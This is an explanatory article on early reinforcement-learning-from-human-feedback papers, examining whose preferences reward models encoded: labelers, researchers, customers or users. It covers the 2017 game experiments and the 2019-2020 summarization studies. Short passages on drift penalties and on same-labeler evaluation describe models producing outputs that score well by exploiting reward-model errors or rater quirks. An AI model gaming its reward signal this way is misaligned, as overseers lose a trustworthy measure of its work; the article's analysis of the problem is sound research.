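# Whose preferences early papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback said they were targeting

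## What does training on human preferences involve, and whose preferences could they be?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs and pick the better one. A second network, called the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the developer then trains the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method in 2017 on video games and simulated robots. OpenAI then applied it to language models, and it became a standard stage in training chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

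The papers that established the method, published between 2017 and 2022, variously describe its target as "human preferences", "the human", "our labelers" and "user intent". These phrases do not refer to the same people. A labeler, whom a developer hires to compare, rate or write outputs, may want something different from what the developer or the user wants.

### From comparisons to a trained model

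For many tasks, nobody can write down a formula for success. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues give the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Most people can recognize a good attempt, but few could define one in terms of the robot's sensor readings. RLHF can be used for such tasks because it only requires people to recognize good attempts.

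With a language model, the developer starts from a network trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This network continues text fluently but does not reliably answer what someone asks, so labelers usually write good answers to a sample of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. The model then writes several responses to the same prompt, and a labeler picks the better of two or ranks the whole set. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave labelers between four and nine responses to rank at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

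The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score for a given prompt and response. Developers need it because reinforcement learning works by trial and error over far more outputs than people could judge. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment, and the program used a learned score for the rest.

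In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Without it, training tends to produce odd outputs that score well only because of errors in the reward model. The cycle can then repeat with new comparisons.

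### How picks become scores

The founding papers turn picks into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two outputs. The predicted chance that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other.

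Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded picks as unsurprising as possible. The measure of surprise is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = − Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

added up, or averaged, over all comparisons. A 50–50 prediction costs 0.69 whichever way the person chose, and a confident prediction that turns out wrong costs a great deal more. Because only gaps enter the formula, adding 100 to every score would change nothing, a point that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make in their survey of the statistics. A score has meaning only against another score for the same prompt.

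### Seven people to three

Suppose a developer collects ten judgements on one pair of outputs, and seven favour A. If p is the predicted chance of A, the total loss is −7 ln p − 3 ln(1 − p). The loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 6.11, compared with 6.93 at p = 0.5 and 7.65 at p = 0.9. The scores that produce a 70% prediction differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Different groups of ten people could split seven to three in favor of A, and the gap would be 0.85 for each. The ten might be like-minded and find the choice close, so that each would pick A 70% of the time and seven happened to do so. Seven might firmly want A and three firmly want B, so that each would give the same answer tomorrow. Or four might want A while the other six have no preference, toss a coin because the form requires an answer, and happen to split evenly.

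Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved the general version in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. Anonymous choices between two options show the overall split but not its source, however many a developer collects. More informative questions would identify the source. If asked the same question twice, the people who waver in the first case would contradict themselves 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), while people with firm preferences never would. A "no preference" button would identify those who choose at random.

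Real data often record less of the disagreement among labelers than the example does. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one labeler judge most comparisons, so disagreement about those pairs could appear only as conflicting choices on similar pairs. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many developers who collect several votes on a pair keep only the majority's answer for training, which would discard the three votes for B in the example.

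The last stage of training can make the imbalance much larger. In Liu and colleagues' idealized solution, training multiplies the model's odds of producing A rather than B by exp(gap/β), where β is the weight on the penalty for drifting. If the model starts at even odds and β = 1, it ends up producing A 70% of the time, matching the vote. With β = 0.1, the odds become (7/3)¹⁰, or roughly 4,800 to 1, so the model almost never produces B, even though three people in ten preferred it.

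If the ten people were trying to answer a question with a right answer, such as which of two summaries invents a fact, the three are probably mistaken and it is sensible to treat their picks as noise. The Bradley-Terry formula treats disagreement this way because, as Liu and colleagues note, it assumes that all labelers share one underlying preference mechanism. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption has worked well on tasks where people largely agree. It is much harder to defend where people want different things.

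Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that in that second situation, when developers pool picks from people who differ, the fitted scores rank outputs by Borda count. Under this old voting rule, an output does well if, averaged over the alternatives, many people prefer it. Their hypothetical example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their picks teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority gains slightly and the poorer students lose information they badly need, because the rule takes no account of how much each person has at stake. Since fitting a reward model works like a vote in this sense, the result also depends on whose picks the developer chooses to include.

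### The candidates

The fitted scores contain no information about who made the judgments. A reader has to work that out from a paper's account of whom the researchers hired, what instructions they gave and how they checked the work. There are five plausible candidates for whose preferences the scores represent.

- **Labelers** make the picks, so their preferences have the most direct route into the reward model.
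- **Researchers**, and through them their employer, write the labeling guidelines (the instructions on what counts as a better output). They also choose whom to hire and rule on hard cases.
- **Customers** are the people and firms that use a developer's model through its programming interface, or API. They can shape training by supplying prompts, as they did for OpenAI's InstructGPT models in 2022, though supplying a prompt is not the same as choosing the winning answer.
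- **End users** use a product that a customer has built on the model. Their wishes arrive second-hand, if at all.
- **Everyone affected** includes people who never touch the model. No step in the basic procedure asks them anything.

These groups can want different things from a single reply. For example, a bank might build a support assistant on a developer's model, and someone might ask it how to close an account. The bank might want the reply to open with an offer meant to persuade them to stay. The person asking wants the steps. The labeler, who sees the text but knows nothing about the bank, picks whichever reply seems more helpful, perhaps following researchers' instructions to favour short ones. The asker's spouse, who shares the account, would have liked a warning.

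### What a paper says and what its procedure favours

A paper's *stated target* is the person or group whose preferences it says it is training toward. Its *target in practice* is the person or group whose judgements the hiring, instructions, data and checks in fact favour. The two can differ even when everyone is honest. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model to predict which summary was better "as judged by our labelers", yet defined the task as producing good summaries "according to our judgments", meaning the researchers' own.

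Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers a way to infer whose preferences a project targets from how it collects its labels. Labelers might serve as an extension of the researchers, applying the researchers' standards to more cases than the researchers have time for. They might supply evidence about a matter of fact or about what a community thinks. Or they might hold some authority of their own, as representatives of the public. Each role calls for different choices about whom to hire, what to ask, how to check the answers and how to combine them. Researchers who test labelers against their own answers and drop the ones who diverge are using them as an extension. Researchers who want to learn what the public thinks need a representative pool and should not treat disagreement as a fault.

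A test against the researchers' answers does not by itself show that the researchers were imposing their taste, because it also catches people who click at random. What the test covers and how strict it is also matter. Still, procedures are better evidence of whose preferences were targeted than the names given to those preferences. Coyne calls a conflict between the two "misattribution". The worry is that if a developer describes a model as following the public's judgement while keeping the important decisions in-house, blame for bad outputs seems to pass to people who never had control.

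### Whose preferences, and what about them?

Knowing exactly whose preferences to target doesn't settle which fact about those people a model should follow. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six possibilities and finds a difficulty with each.

| The model follows | Meaning | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | Literal obedience goes wrong, as King Midas found |
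| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may intend something harmful or misinformed |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour shows I prefer | People choose things that hurt them or others, and learn to want less when they have little |
| Informed (ideal) preferences | What I would want if rational and informed | Someone has to correct my actual choices, and a well-informed person can still want to do harm |
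| Interests | What is objectively good for me | Stealing might be in my interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | People disagree about values, and someone must have the right to choose |

Gabriel leans toward aligning AI with values, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and mostly discusses one person directing one machine. In RLHF, however, a labeler usually judges a reply to somebody else's request. The labeler's choice most resembles a revealed preference, but the labeler is a paid worker answering a question that researchers have framed. The choice reflects the labeler's own taste if researchers ask which reply the labeler likes, and the labeler's guess at a stranger's intentions if they ask which reply better serves the person who wrote the prompt.

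Some later writers doubt that preferences are the right target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful as proxies for those things but should not be the goal. If that is right, a perfectly representative sample of people's choices would settle whose preferences went into the reward model, but training could still aim at the wrong thing. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the questions of whose preferences, goals or well-being should count and in what way.

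The founding papers often name preferences as the target without specifying whose preferences they mean. The phrase "human preferences", for example, doesn't identify which humans. Ouyang and colleagues describe their aim as "user intent", which specifies both the target and whose it is. But the labelers who made the comparisons were not the users who had written the prompts, so they had to infer what those users meant.

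## Who was "the human" in the papers of 2017 and 2018?

Early research on using a person's reactions to train programs usually assumed one teacher with one goal. Several of the experiments involved no teacher.

### Trainers and experts before 2017

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced a system called TAMER. A person watches a program play a game and presses one key to approve of what it just did or another to disapprove. The program learns to predict the key presses and picks the action with the highest predicted approval. It doesn't receive the game's score, so Knox and Stone describe the best behaviour as "defined solely by the trainer", who could teach the program anything it can represent.

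In their experiments, Knox and Stone told all the trainers to aim for the highest score and then graded the programs on it, because they saw no practical way to measure success against whatever standard a trainer had in mind. Nine people taught programs to play Tetris, and nineteen taught a simulated car to rock back and forth until it could climb a steep hill. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program.

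Knox and Stone (2009) also posted their instructions online. An email invited AI students and postdocs to train a Tetris player "to your preference" and promised vodka or a dinner to whoever trained the highest scorer. People training a car read that one of the biggest dangers to the results was a trainer who decided the car was "good enough" when it could be much better. The experiment would have counted this as poor training, even though the trainer had got what they wanted.

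Two papers from 2012 relied on comparisons, as RLHF does, but their experiments used no human judges. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, describe an "expert" who cannot write down a reward or demonstrate the task but can rank what the program does. In their tests, a fixed rule replaced the expert. For a simulated cancer treatment, the rule ranked courses of drugs by the sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months, lowest first. A patient or doctor might weigh the two differently. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, wrote an "automated expert" that compared short clips with a target behaviour they designed by hand.

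These researchers wrote the preferences themselves because they wanted to know whether an algorithm could recover a goal from a few dozen rankings, and they could only check the answer if they already knew the goal. But they still called the source of the rankings an expert, and later work kept doing so.

### "Our values" and one overseer

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that they followed the same basic approach as Akrour's group. They scaled it up to large neural networks and used feedback from real people, where Wilson's group had used software. They were less consistent about whose wishes this feedback was supposed to express.

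"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) raises the worry in its introduction that the objectives of AI systems might not match "our values", and suggests that communicating "our actual objectives" would be a significant step towards fixing this. "Our" could mean the authors, the people who build AI or everyone. A page later, the list of requirements for a method includes letting "non-expert users" teach the program. The formal description assumes a single "human overseer", and the program's goal is to produce behaviour this person prefers while asking as few questions as possible. The conclusion gives the long-term aim as powerful systems working "in the service of complex human values".

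The formal description is the most precise of these. Christiano and colleagues note that their set-up is a special case of a cooperative game, defined by other researchers, in which a robot tries to maximize a human's own reward function. In most of their experiments the human was a contractor. Taken literally, then, the description implies that the simulated robots were meant to satisfy the contractors' own preferences, which is odd because the contractors presumably did not care how a simulated robot walked. The researchers' two tests of success show that they were aiming at something else.

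The *quantitative* test uses a task that already has a reward function r, a formula that awards points for each step of play. The researchers hide r from the program. Take two clips of k steps each, A and B. A person's preferences are "generated by" r if the person prefers A to B whenever

r(A₁) + … + r(Aₖ) > r(B₁) + … + r(Bₖ),

in other words, whenever A earns more points in total. If that holds, a program that has learned the person's preferences should score nearly as well on r as a program trained on r directly. So the researchers trained on people's picks and reported the score on r.

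The more the labelers' preferences differ from what the score rewards, the less this tests whether the program learned them. If a contractor had preferred to see the robot fall over, a program that learned that preference perfectly would have failed the test.

The *qualitative* test is for tasks with no reward function. The researchers start from a goal stated in ordinary language, a person judges clips by how well they fulfil it, and readers can watch videos of the result. Christiano and colleagues say this is where their method would be useful in practice.

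### What the contractors saw

For each task, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. They could pick a clip, declare a tie, or click "can't tell". The researchers left "can't tell" pairs out of the data.

The general instruction was to choose the clip in which "better things happen", and a guide defined "better" for each task. In Pong it was good to knock the ball past the opponent's paddle and bad to let it past your own. In BeamRider it was good to shoot enemy ships and very bad to get shot. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was for the robot's centre to move to the right, and its height broke ties. Reacher was a robot arm with a green dot that should stay close to a red one. Its guide ranked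 a clip in which the arm is near for a while and far for a while below one in which it stays at a middling distance throughout. Contractors on the Atari games also had to play the game for five minutes first, because a two-second clip means little to someone who has never seen the game.

These rules closely follow what the games and benchmarks already reward. The guide's two entries for Enduro, a driving game, are the clearest sign of where the preferences came from. In the ordinary version, contractors should favour passing as many cars as possible. In "even mode", they should favour staying level with the other cars. A clip of a clean overtake is therefore good under the first entry and bad under the second, whatever the contractor's own taste in driving.

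The researchers also adapted the tasks to human judges. The standard robotics benchmarks penalize large torques, or twisting forces at the joints. People can't see torque in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty, reasoning that a reward containing it would represent human preferences poorly. This made the comparison fairer, but it also narrowed human preferences to what someone can see in a second and a half of video. The owner of a real robot might care a good deal about strain on its joints. In the Atari games, the researchers blacked out the on-screen score so that the program could not infer the goal from it.

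Contractors did not do all of the judging, as the following table shows.

| Task | Who compared the clips | Source of the goal | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six simulated robotics tasks | Contractors, 700 comparisons per task | Existing benchmark, restated in the guide | Hidden reward |
| Reacher and Cheetah | An author, 700 comparisons per task | Existing benchmark | Hidden reward |
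| Seven Atari games | Contractors, 5,500 comparisons per game | The game's scoring, restated in the guide | Hidden score |
| Backflip, running on one leg, keeping level in Enduro | The authors, 800 to 1,300 comparisons per behaviour | The authors | Watching the result |

An author stepped in to give feedback on Reacher and Cheetah because of time constraints. The last row matters more because its tasks were the only ones with no reward function, and so the only ones that resembled the method's intended use. People who had designed the algorithm taught the simulated robot to backflip, land upright and flip again, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time. This impressive demonstration became the paper's best-known result. But the abstract refers to "(non-expert) human preferences" and then to teaching novel behaviours with about an hour of human time, so a reader could easily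 conclude that a non-expert taught the backflip.

The contractor guide includes Enduro's even mode, so contractors may have worked on that behaviour at some point. But the paper says its authors gave the feedback for the reported version.

### How the picks compared with a perfect reading of the score

To see how much people's mistakes worsened the results, Christiano and colleagues also replaced the contractors with a "synthetic oracle," a program that always preferred the clip with more points.

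On the eight robotics tasks, training with 700 labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the real reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task. On Atari, 5,500 human comparisons did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones (40% fewer). Results varied a lot by game. On Q*bert, the program never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, while the others average three or five, so small differences between the two are weak evidence.

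On two tasks, human feedback worked better than one would expect of an imperfect substitute for the score. The first was Ant, a four-legged robot that earns most of its reward by moving to the right. Human feedback clearly beat synthetic feedback on this task. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to their instructions, which told contractors to give first priority to the robot "standing upright" and to use speed only as a tie-breaker. The benchmark's reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful than the instruction. A robot that has learned to stay on its feet can then learn to run, so putting posture first led to a higher score even though the reward is mostly for running.

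The other was Enduro, where a program acting at random rarely overtakes another car and so has little chance to learn that overtaking earns points. Contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the program trained on this partial credit outperformed the standard algorithm trained on the real score.

### Were the labelers sensors?

These experiments can naturally be read as using the labelers as sensors, like the thermometer in a heating system. The researchers had a goal that the program had no access to, and the labelers' choices gave it information about that goal. In Coyne's terms, the labelers were an extension of the researchers.

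Much of the procedure assumed that it did not matter who gave the feedback. That is why an author could stand in for contractors on Reacher and Cheetah and the results could go on the same chart as the others. The researchers listed inconsistency between contractors labeling the same run, along with human error, among the possible reasons for weaker results. They did not consider that the contractors might want different things, which seems reasonable for Pong.

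The training formula makes the same assumption. Christiano and colleagues modified the Bradley-Terry model by supposing that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance that someone picks A over B then becomes

P(A over B) = 0.9 × σ(gap) + 0.05,

where the gap is A's score minus B's. However far apart the scores are, the prediction never goes above 95% or below 5%. The researchers explain that people have a constant chance of making an error, even on easy pairs. This is sensible for someone who presses the wrong arrow key after three hours of clips. It also means that when a contractor firmly and repeatedly prefers the "wrong" clip, the model has a ready explanation that does not involve the contractor's preferences.

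On Ant, however, the synthetic oracle's feedback matched the score perfectly, yet training on the contractors' feedback scored higher because the researchers had asked them to look for something slightly different. So the contractors were conveying the researchers' instructions, and the score only measured how well those instructions worked. This strengthens the case that the researchers' preferences were the target. The result is also early evidence of how much a single phrase in the labeling guidelines can change what a model learns, although it comes from one run.

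The Enduro contractors used some judgement of their own about how to reach the goal. They were instructed to favour passing cars and not getting passed, and they chose to give credit for closing in on other cars. In the BeamRider guide, shooting a ship is good and getting shot is very bad, but the guide doesn't specify how many ships are worth a life, so each contractor had to decide that alone. In both games, though, the contractors were choosing how to serve a goal that someone else had picked.

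This reading doesn't fit the backflip, which had no hidden score and no contractor to judge it. "Do a backflip" leaves open how high to jump, how to land and whether to go again. The author settled such questions by choosing between clips, perhaps without having thought about them beforehand. Apart from misclicks, those choices couldn't be wrong, because the author's preference was the standard. Here the program did learn one person's preferences, as the formal description says, and that person was a researcher.

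In the 2017 experiments, no non-expert taught a program what they themselves wanted. The contractor experiments show that people without training in AI can convey a goal they have been given, and the backflip shows that the method can learn a goal that exists only in someone's head. It was reasonable to expect that non-experts could also teach goals of their own. But the paper's hope of serving "complex human values" goes well beyond that, because contractors would have had their own views about values, which nobody had yet asked for.

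The follow-up by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, assumes a person "who has an intention for the agent's task" and who prefers whichever clip comes closer to the intended goal. Its definitions thus treat the person as a sensor of progress towards a goal. In all nine games, that goal was again to do well by the game's own score. A synthetic oracle supplied the preferences in most of the experiments. In the rest, they came from contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, whom the researchers told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. The person with an intention was therefore a modelling assumption.

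### The user and the operator

Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, listed first and second on the 2017 paper, each defined alignment in 2018. Both definitions are more precise than "our values", and both refer to a single person.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) ask how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", wording that OpenAI later borrowed for InstructGPT. They propose training a reward model on the user's own feedback. They assume that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it.

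The user in this scheme has the intention, gives the feedback, and receives the result. That is realistic for someone who wants a program to order dinner. In the experiments Leike and colleagues were building on, researchers chose the goal, contractors gave the feedback, and nobody had any use for the result. Different people also fill these roles for a commercial chatbot, and calling them all "the user" hides the fact that one has to guess what another wants.

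Leike and colleagues state the limits of their target more plainly than the other founding documents from 2017 and 2018 do. In a disclaimer early in the paper, they set aside what they call the "preference payload": whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine and trade off the preferences of different users, and when an agent ought to disobey. They leave these questions out "despite their obvious importance" and say they are discussing how to align "a single agent to a single user".

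They also make a stronger claim, that the approach is agnostic about ethics, the user's preferences and the legal or social framework, provided someone can supply enough feedback. This is plausible for one user, since the algorithm will fit a vegetarian's choice of dinner as readily as anyone else's. It is much less plausible for several users, because pooling their comparisons already amounts to a vote by something like Borda count, even if nobody chose that rule. To keep the method neutral, the developer would have to decide how to combine people's preferences before fitting the model, which is one of the questions in the payload.

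The question of when an agent should disobey arises even with one user, who may want help harming someone else. Leike and colleagues discuss unacceptable outcomes, such as an email that an assistant should never write or a cooking robot that uses poisonous ingredients. But they treat these as things the user would not want, to be prevented through better feedback. Their framework does not address outcomes that suit the user but are unacceptable to everyone else.

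*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* later distinguished *single-principal* alignment, which means satisfying one person's preferences, from *multi-principal* alignment, which means satisfying the combined preferences of several people. Leike and colleagues chose the single-principal problem. The 2017 paper also defined its goal for one overseer, but it trained on choices made by several contractors. This did little harm because the contractors all had the same instructions and no reason to disagree with them.

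To measure alignment, Leike and colleagues reproduce charts from Ibarz and colleagues that plot the learned reward against the true Atari score. They explain that for a fully aligned reward, all the points would lie on a straight line. By this measure, alignment was good in Beamrider, Hero and Q*bert and poor in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. They describe the learned rewards as coming from "user preferences", but the charts measure agreement with a score that a game designer wrote decades earlier. Leike and colleagues recommend such tests because a researcher can hide the real score from the algorithm and "pretend it is unavailable". These tests are a sound way to find bugs, but they don't show whether the method captures what an actual user intends.

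Christiano had offered his own definition of alignment in April 2018, in which an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Suppose the operator prefers oranges, but an assistant buys apples because it believes the operator likes them. By Christiano's definition, the assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned, because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. Knowing the operator better would make it more useful, but not more aligned.

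"Operator" suggests whoever runs the system. For a language model, that would more naturally mean the developer or a customer than a contractor or a member of the public. Christiano did not say how someone becomes the operator, or what an AI should do if it has two operators who disagree. He separated the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out which thing is right, and used "alignment" only for the first. He also conceded that "what the operator wants" was even less clear than "trying".

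He said he had previously used "the alignment problem" for the broader task of building AI that shares human values, including clarifying what those values are. Researchers can make progress on the narrower problem without first settling moral philosophy. But under the narrower meaning, an AI that faithfully serves a cruel operator counts as aligned, and so does one whose operator has badly misjudged their own interests. Calling an AI aligned therefore no longer implies that the outcome is good for people in general.

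The two definitions also require different evidence. Leike and colleagues define alignment by behaviour, which can in principle be tested against what the user intended. Christiano defines it by motive, and the apples example shows why behaviour alone cannot establish motive. The 2017 experiments compared scores, so they are more relevant to the behavioural definition.

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Christiano restated his definition of an aligned AI as one that is trying to do "what you want it to do". Within a few sentences he had switched from "you" to "we", and his standard example of failure was an AI that wants a great many paperclips when humanity wants human flourishing. The switch doesn't matter in that example, because no user, operator or contractor wants the paperclips. This may largely explain why researchers who were mainly worried about such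 failures could leave "the human" undefined for so long. A robot that will not do a backflip also fails everyone in the same way, but somebody has to choose whose opinion counts when a summary or a chatbot's answer pleases one reader and fails another.

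## Whose idea of a good summary did the summarization studies train toward?

When OpenAI moved RLHF from video games to text in 2019, its researchers read the trained model's output and found they disagreed with the labelers about what was good. A year later, they ran a second study with procedures designed to remove that disagreement.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started from a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid physical detail. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. About 5,000 picks were enough for the book passages, while the main summarization models used 60,000.

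The labelers worked through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Ziegler and colleagues sent Scale written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves. The 2017 guide for video games could restate each game's scoring, but summaries have no score. The instructions for Reddit posts described a good summary as one that was "useful and a good summary in general", stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A bad summary included information not in the post. Labelers had to infer most of the meaning of "good" from the examples or decide it for themselves.

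The instructions for cheerful continuations were more definite. Labelers were never to choose sexually explicit or offensive text, however happy it was. When a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, the model learned to write sexually explicit text whatever the opening passage. The labelers had evidently followed the rule, which was the researchers' preference whether or not the labelers shared it.

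### Did the labelers and the authors want the same thing?

In their main text, Ziegler and colleagues report that they agreed with each other on about 60% of four-way choices, where chance is 25%, but with the labelers on only 38% of sentiment choices and 46% of choices between Reddit summaries. However, the table in their appendix lists 38% and 46% as the agreement between pairs of labelers, and lists the agreement between an author and a labeler as 44% (±5) on sentiment and 38% (±5) on summaries. The appendix is probably right, since it sets out every pairing with its margin of error. In both versions, labelers agreed with the authors much less often than the authors agreed with each other.

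The appendix figures also help to distinguish carelessness from a different standard. Suppose a labeler answers as an author would some of the time and otherwise guesses. For two such labelers to agree on 46% of summaries, each must answer like an author about 76% of the time. A labeler and an author should then agree on

25% + 0.76 × (61% − 25%) ≈ 52%

of choices, where 61% is the authors' agreement with each other. The measured figure was 38%. For sentiment, the same calculation predicts 47%, which is close to the measured 44%. So the labelers who judged cheerfulness look like less careful versions of the authors, while those who judged summaries seem to have been applying a standard of their own. The margins are wide enough that this is only suggestive, but the summaries themselves point the same way.

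The models trained on 60,000 labeler choices mostly copied from the source text, using whole sentences from it 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labelers still preferred their output to the human-written reference summaries that came with each dataset on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They slightly preferred an even cruder method, copying the first three sentences of the text, which beat the trained models by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

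OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), acknowledged in its first sentence that the labelers' preferences "did not always match our own". The researchers thought the reference summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better.

One explanation is that the labelers followed their instructions, which penalized inaccuracy but did not mention copying. A copied sentence is usually true. When OpenAI checked 30 summaries from each dataset, it found the copying models accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles. Models trained to imitate the reference summaries were accurate on 8 and 19. But this does not explain why labelers also preferred copies to human-written summaries that OpenAI considered accurate. OpenAI suggested that they did this because they wanted to work quickly and that choosing whichever summary copied was a fast rule to follow.

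Scale's quality control may have helped such a rule spread. According to the appendix, Scale first taught the task to a few trusted labelers and collected questions on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these questions into its freelancers' work and removed those who did poorly on them. It only sometimes compared answers with the authors' own labels, so a freelancer kept the job mainly by agreeing with Scale's trusted labelers. Nobody reported checking whether those labelers favoured copying, but if they did, a freelancer who preferred good paraphrases would have looked unreliable.

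### Why evaluation by the same labelers was "perilous"

Ziegler and colleagues used Scale's labelers again to test the finished models, a choice they called "perilous". A high score shows that the models learned to fit the labelers' choices, but not that those choices capture what the researchers care about. Training also rewards a model for exploiting any quirk in how the labelers work, and labelers with the same quirk will then give it high marks. The researchers described the 96% win over the reference summaries as worrisome, though it was an excellent result by the study's own measure.

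The researchers often judged the models themselves during the project, because they trusted one another to do the task honestly. But they felt "epistemically uneasy" about publishing those judgements and reported only the accuracy counts. They don't explain the unease, but presumably they thought that researchers who grade their own model have a stake in the result. They included samples so that readers could decide for themselves.

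Ziegler and colleagues attributed only part of the disagreement to haste. Each of the four summaries usually has some fault, and people can sincerely disagree about whether an omission is worse than an awkward sentence. They doubted that collecting more votes would fully solve this, and suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary. In their conclusion, though, they named "data quality" as the main limit on their results. If the labelers simply wanted a different kind of summary than the researchers did, their picks were still good data about their own preferences, and poor data only about the researchers'.

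### Bringing labelers into line

Stiennon and colleagues quoted the mismatch reported in the 2019 paper and set out to fix it. They defined a good summary by their own judgements, and explained that they hired labelers because they had "limited capacity to do comparisons." They judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed a Reddit post to someone who read only the summary. According to OpenAI's blog post about the study, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour regardless of how many summaries they judged, which removed one reason to rush.

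The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers, discussed disagreements with them and drafted instructions for a larger group, so the first labelers may have had some influence on the standard. Later recruits had less opportunity to influence it, because they went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept recruits who met minimums for speed and for agreement with the researchers' own choices.

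The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They gave no rule for trading one against another and told labelers they would learn this "through practice and feedback". The researchers therefore defined much of what counted as a good summary through their corrections.

Once the regular work began, labelers wrote down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up. They then rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could find disagreements and show them to the labelers. The researchers also answered some of the questions to compare each labeler's answers with their own. They ran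 a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes made one-to-one video calls to discuss disagreements. They fired the lowest-performing workers. Ouyang and colleagues kept the onboarding, the detailed instructions and the chat room for InstructGPT.

The researchers' judgements also affected which reward model they used. For each labeler, they estimated how confident the labeler had to be to agree with the researchers 80% of the time. They then chose between candidate reward models using only the comparisons above that threshold. This is a clear case of what Coyne calls using labelers as an extension of the researchers.

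Still, Stiennon and colleagues sometimes accepted the labelers' view. In a test on news articles, labelers again preferred the first three sentences to the reference summary. Surprised, the researchers examined a sample of 143 judgements. In 20 of them, labelers had strongly preferred the opening sentences. Of the reference summaries rejected in those cases, 13 left out a key point and 10 included information that was not in the article, probably because the news sites had written them as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the labelers' choices were reasonable. Some of what the 2019 paper called a mismatch may therefore have been labelers noticing real faults.

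In 2019, Scale's labelers preferred the opening sentences of a Reddit post to its reference summary on 97% of posts. In 2020, the trained labelers rated simple copying of Reddit posts poorly. The second study also discarded very short reference summaries, which would have made the remaining ones harder to beat. But the change was so large that the instructions and training had probably also changed the standard that labelers applied.

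### How closely did they match?

Stiennon and colleagues measured the result by comparing labelers' and researchers' choices between summaries from a single baseline model. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). Chance agreement was 50% because people now chose between two summaries, so figures in the following table should be compared only within a row.

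| Task | Two researchers | Two labelers | A researcher and a labeler | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuations, 2019 | 62% | 38% | 44% | 25% |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | 61% | 46% | 38% | 25% |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 73% | 69% | 77% | 50% |

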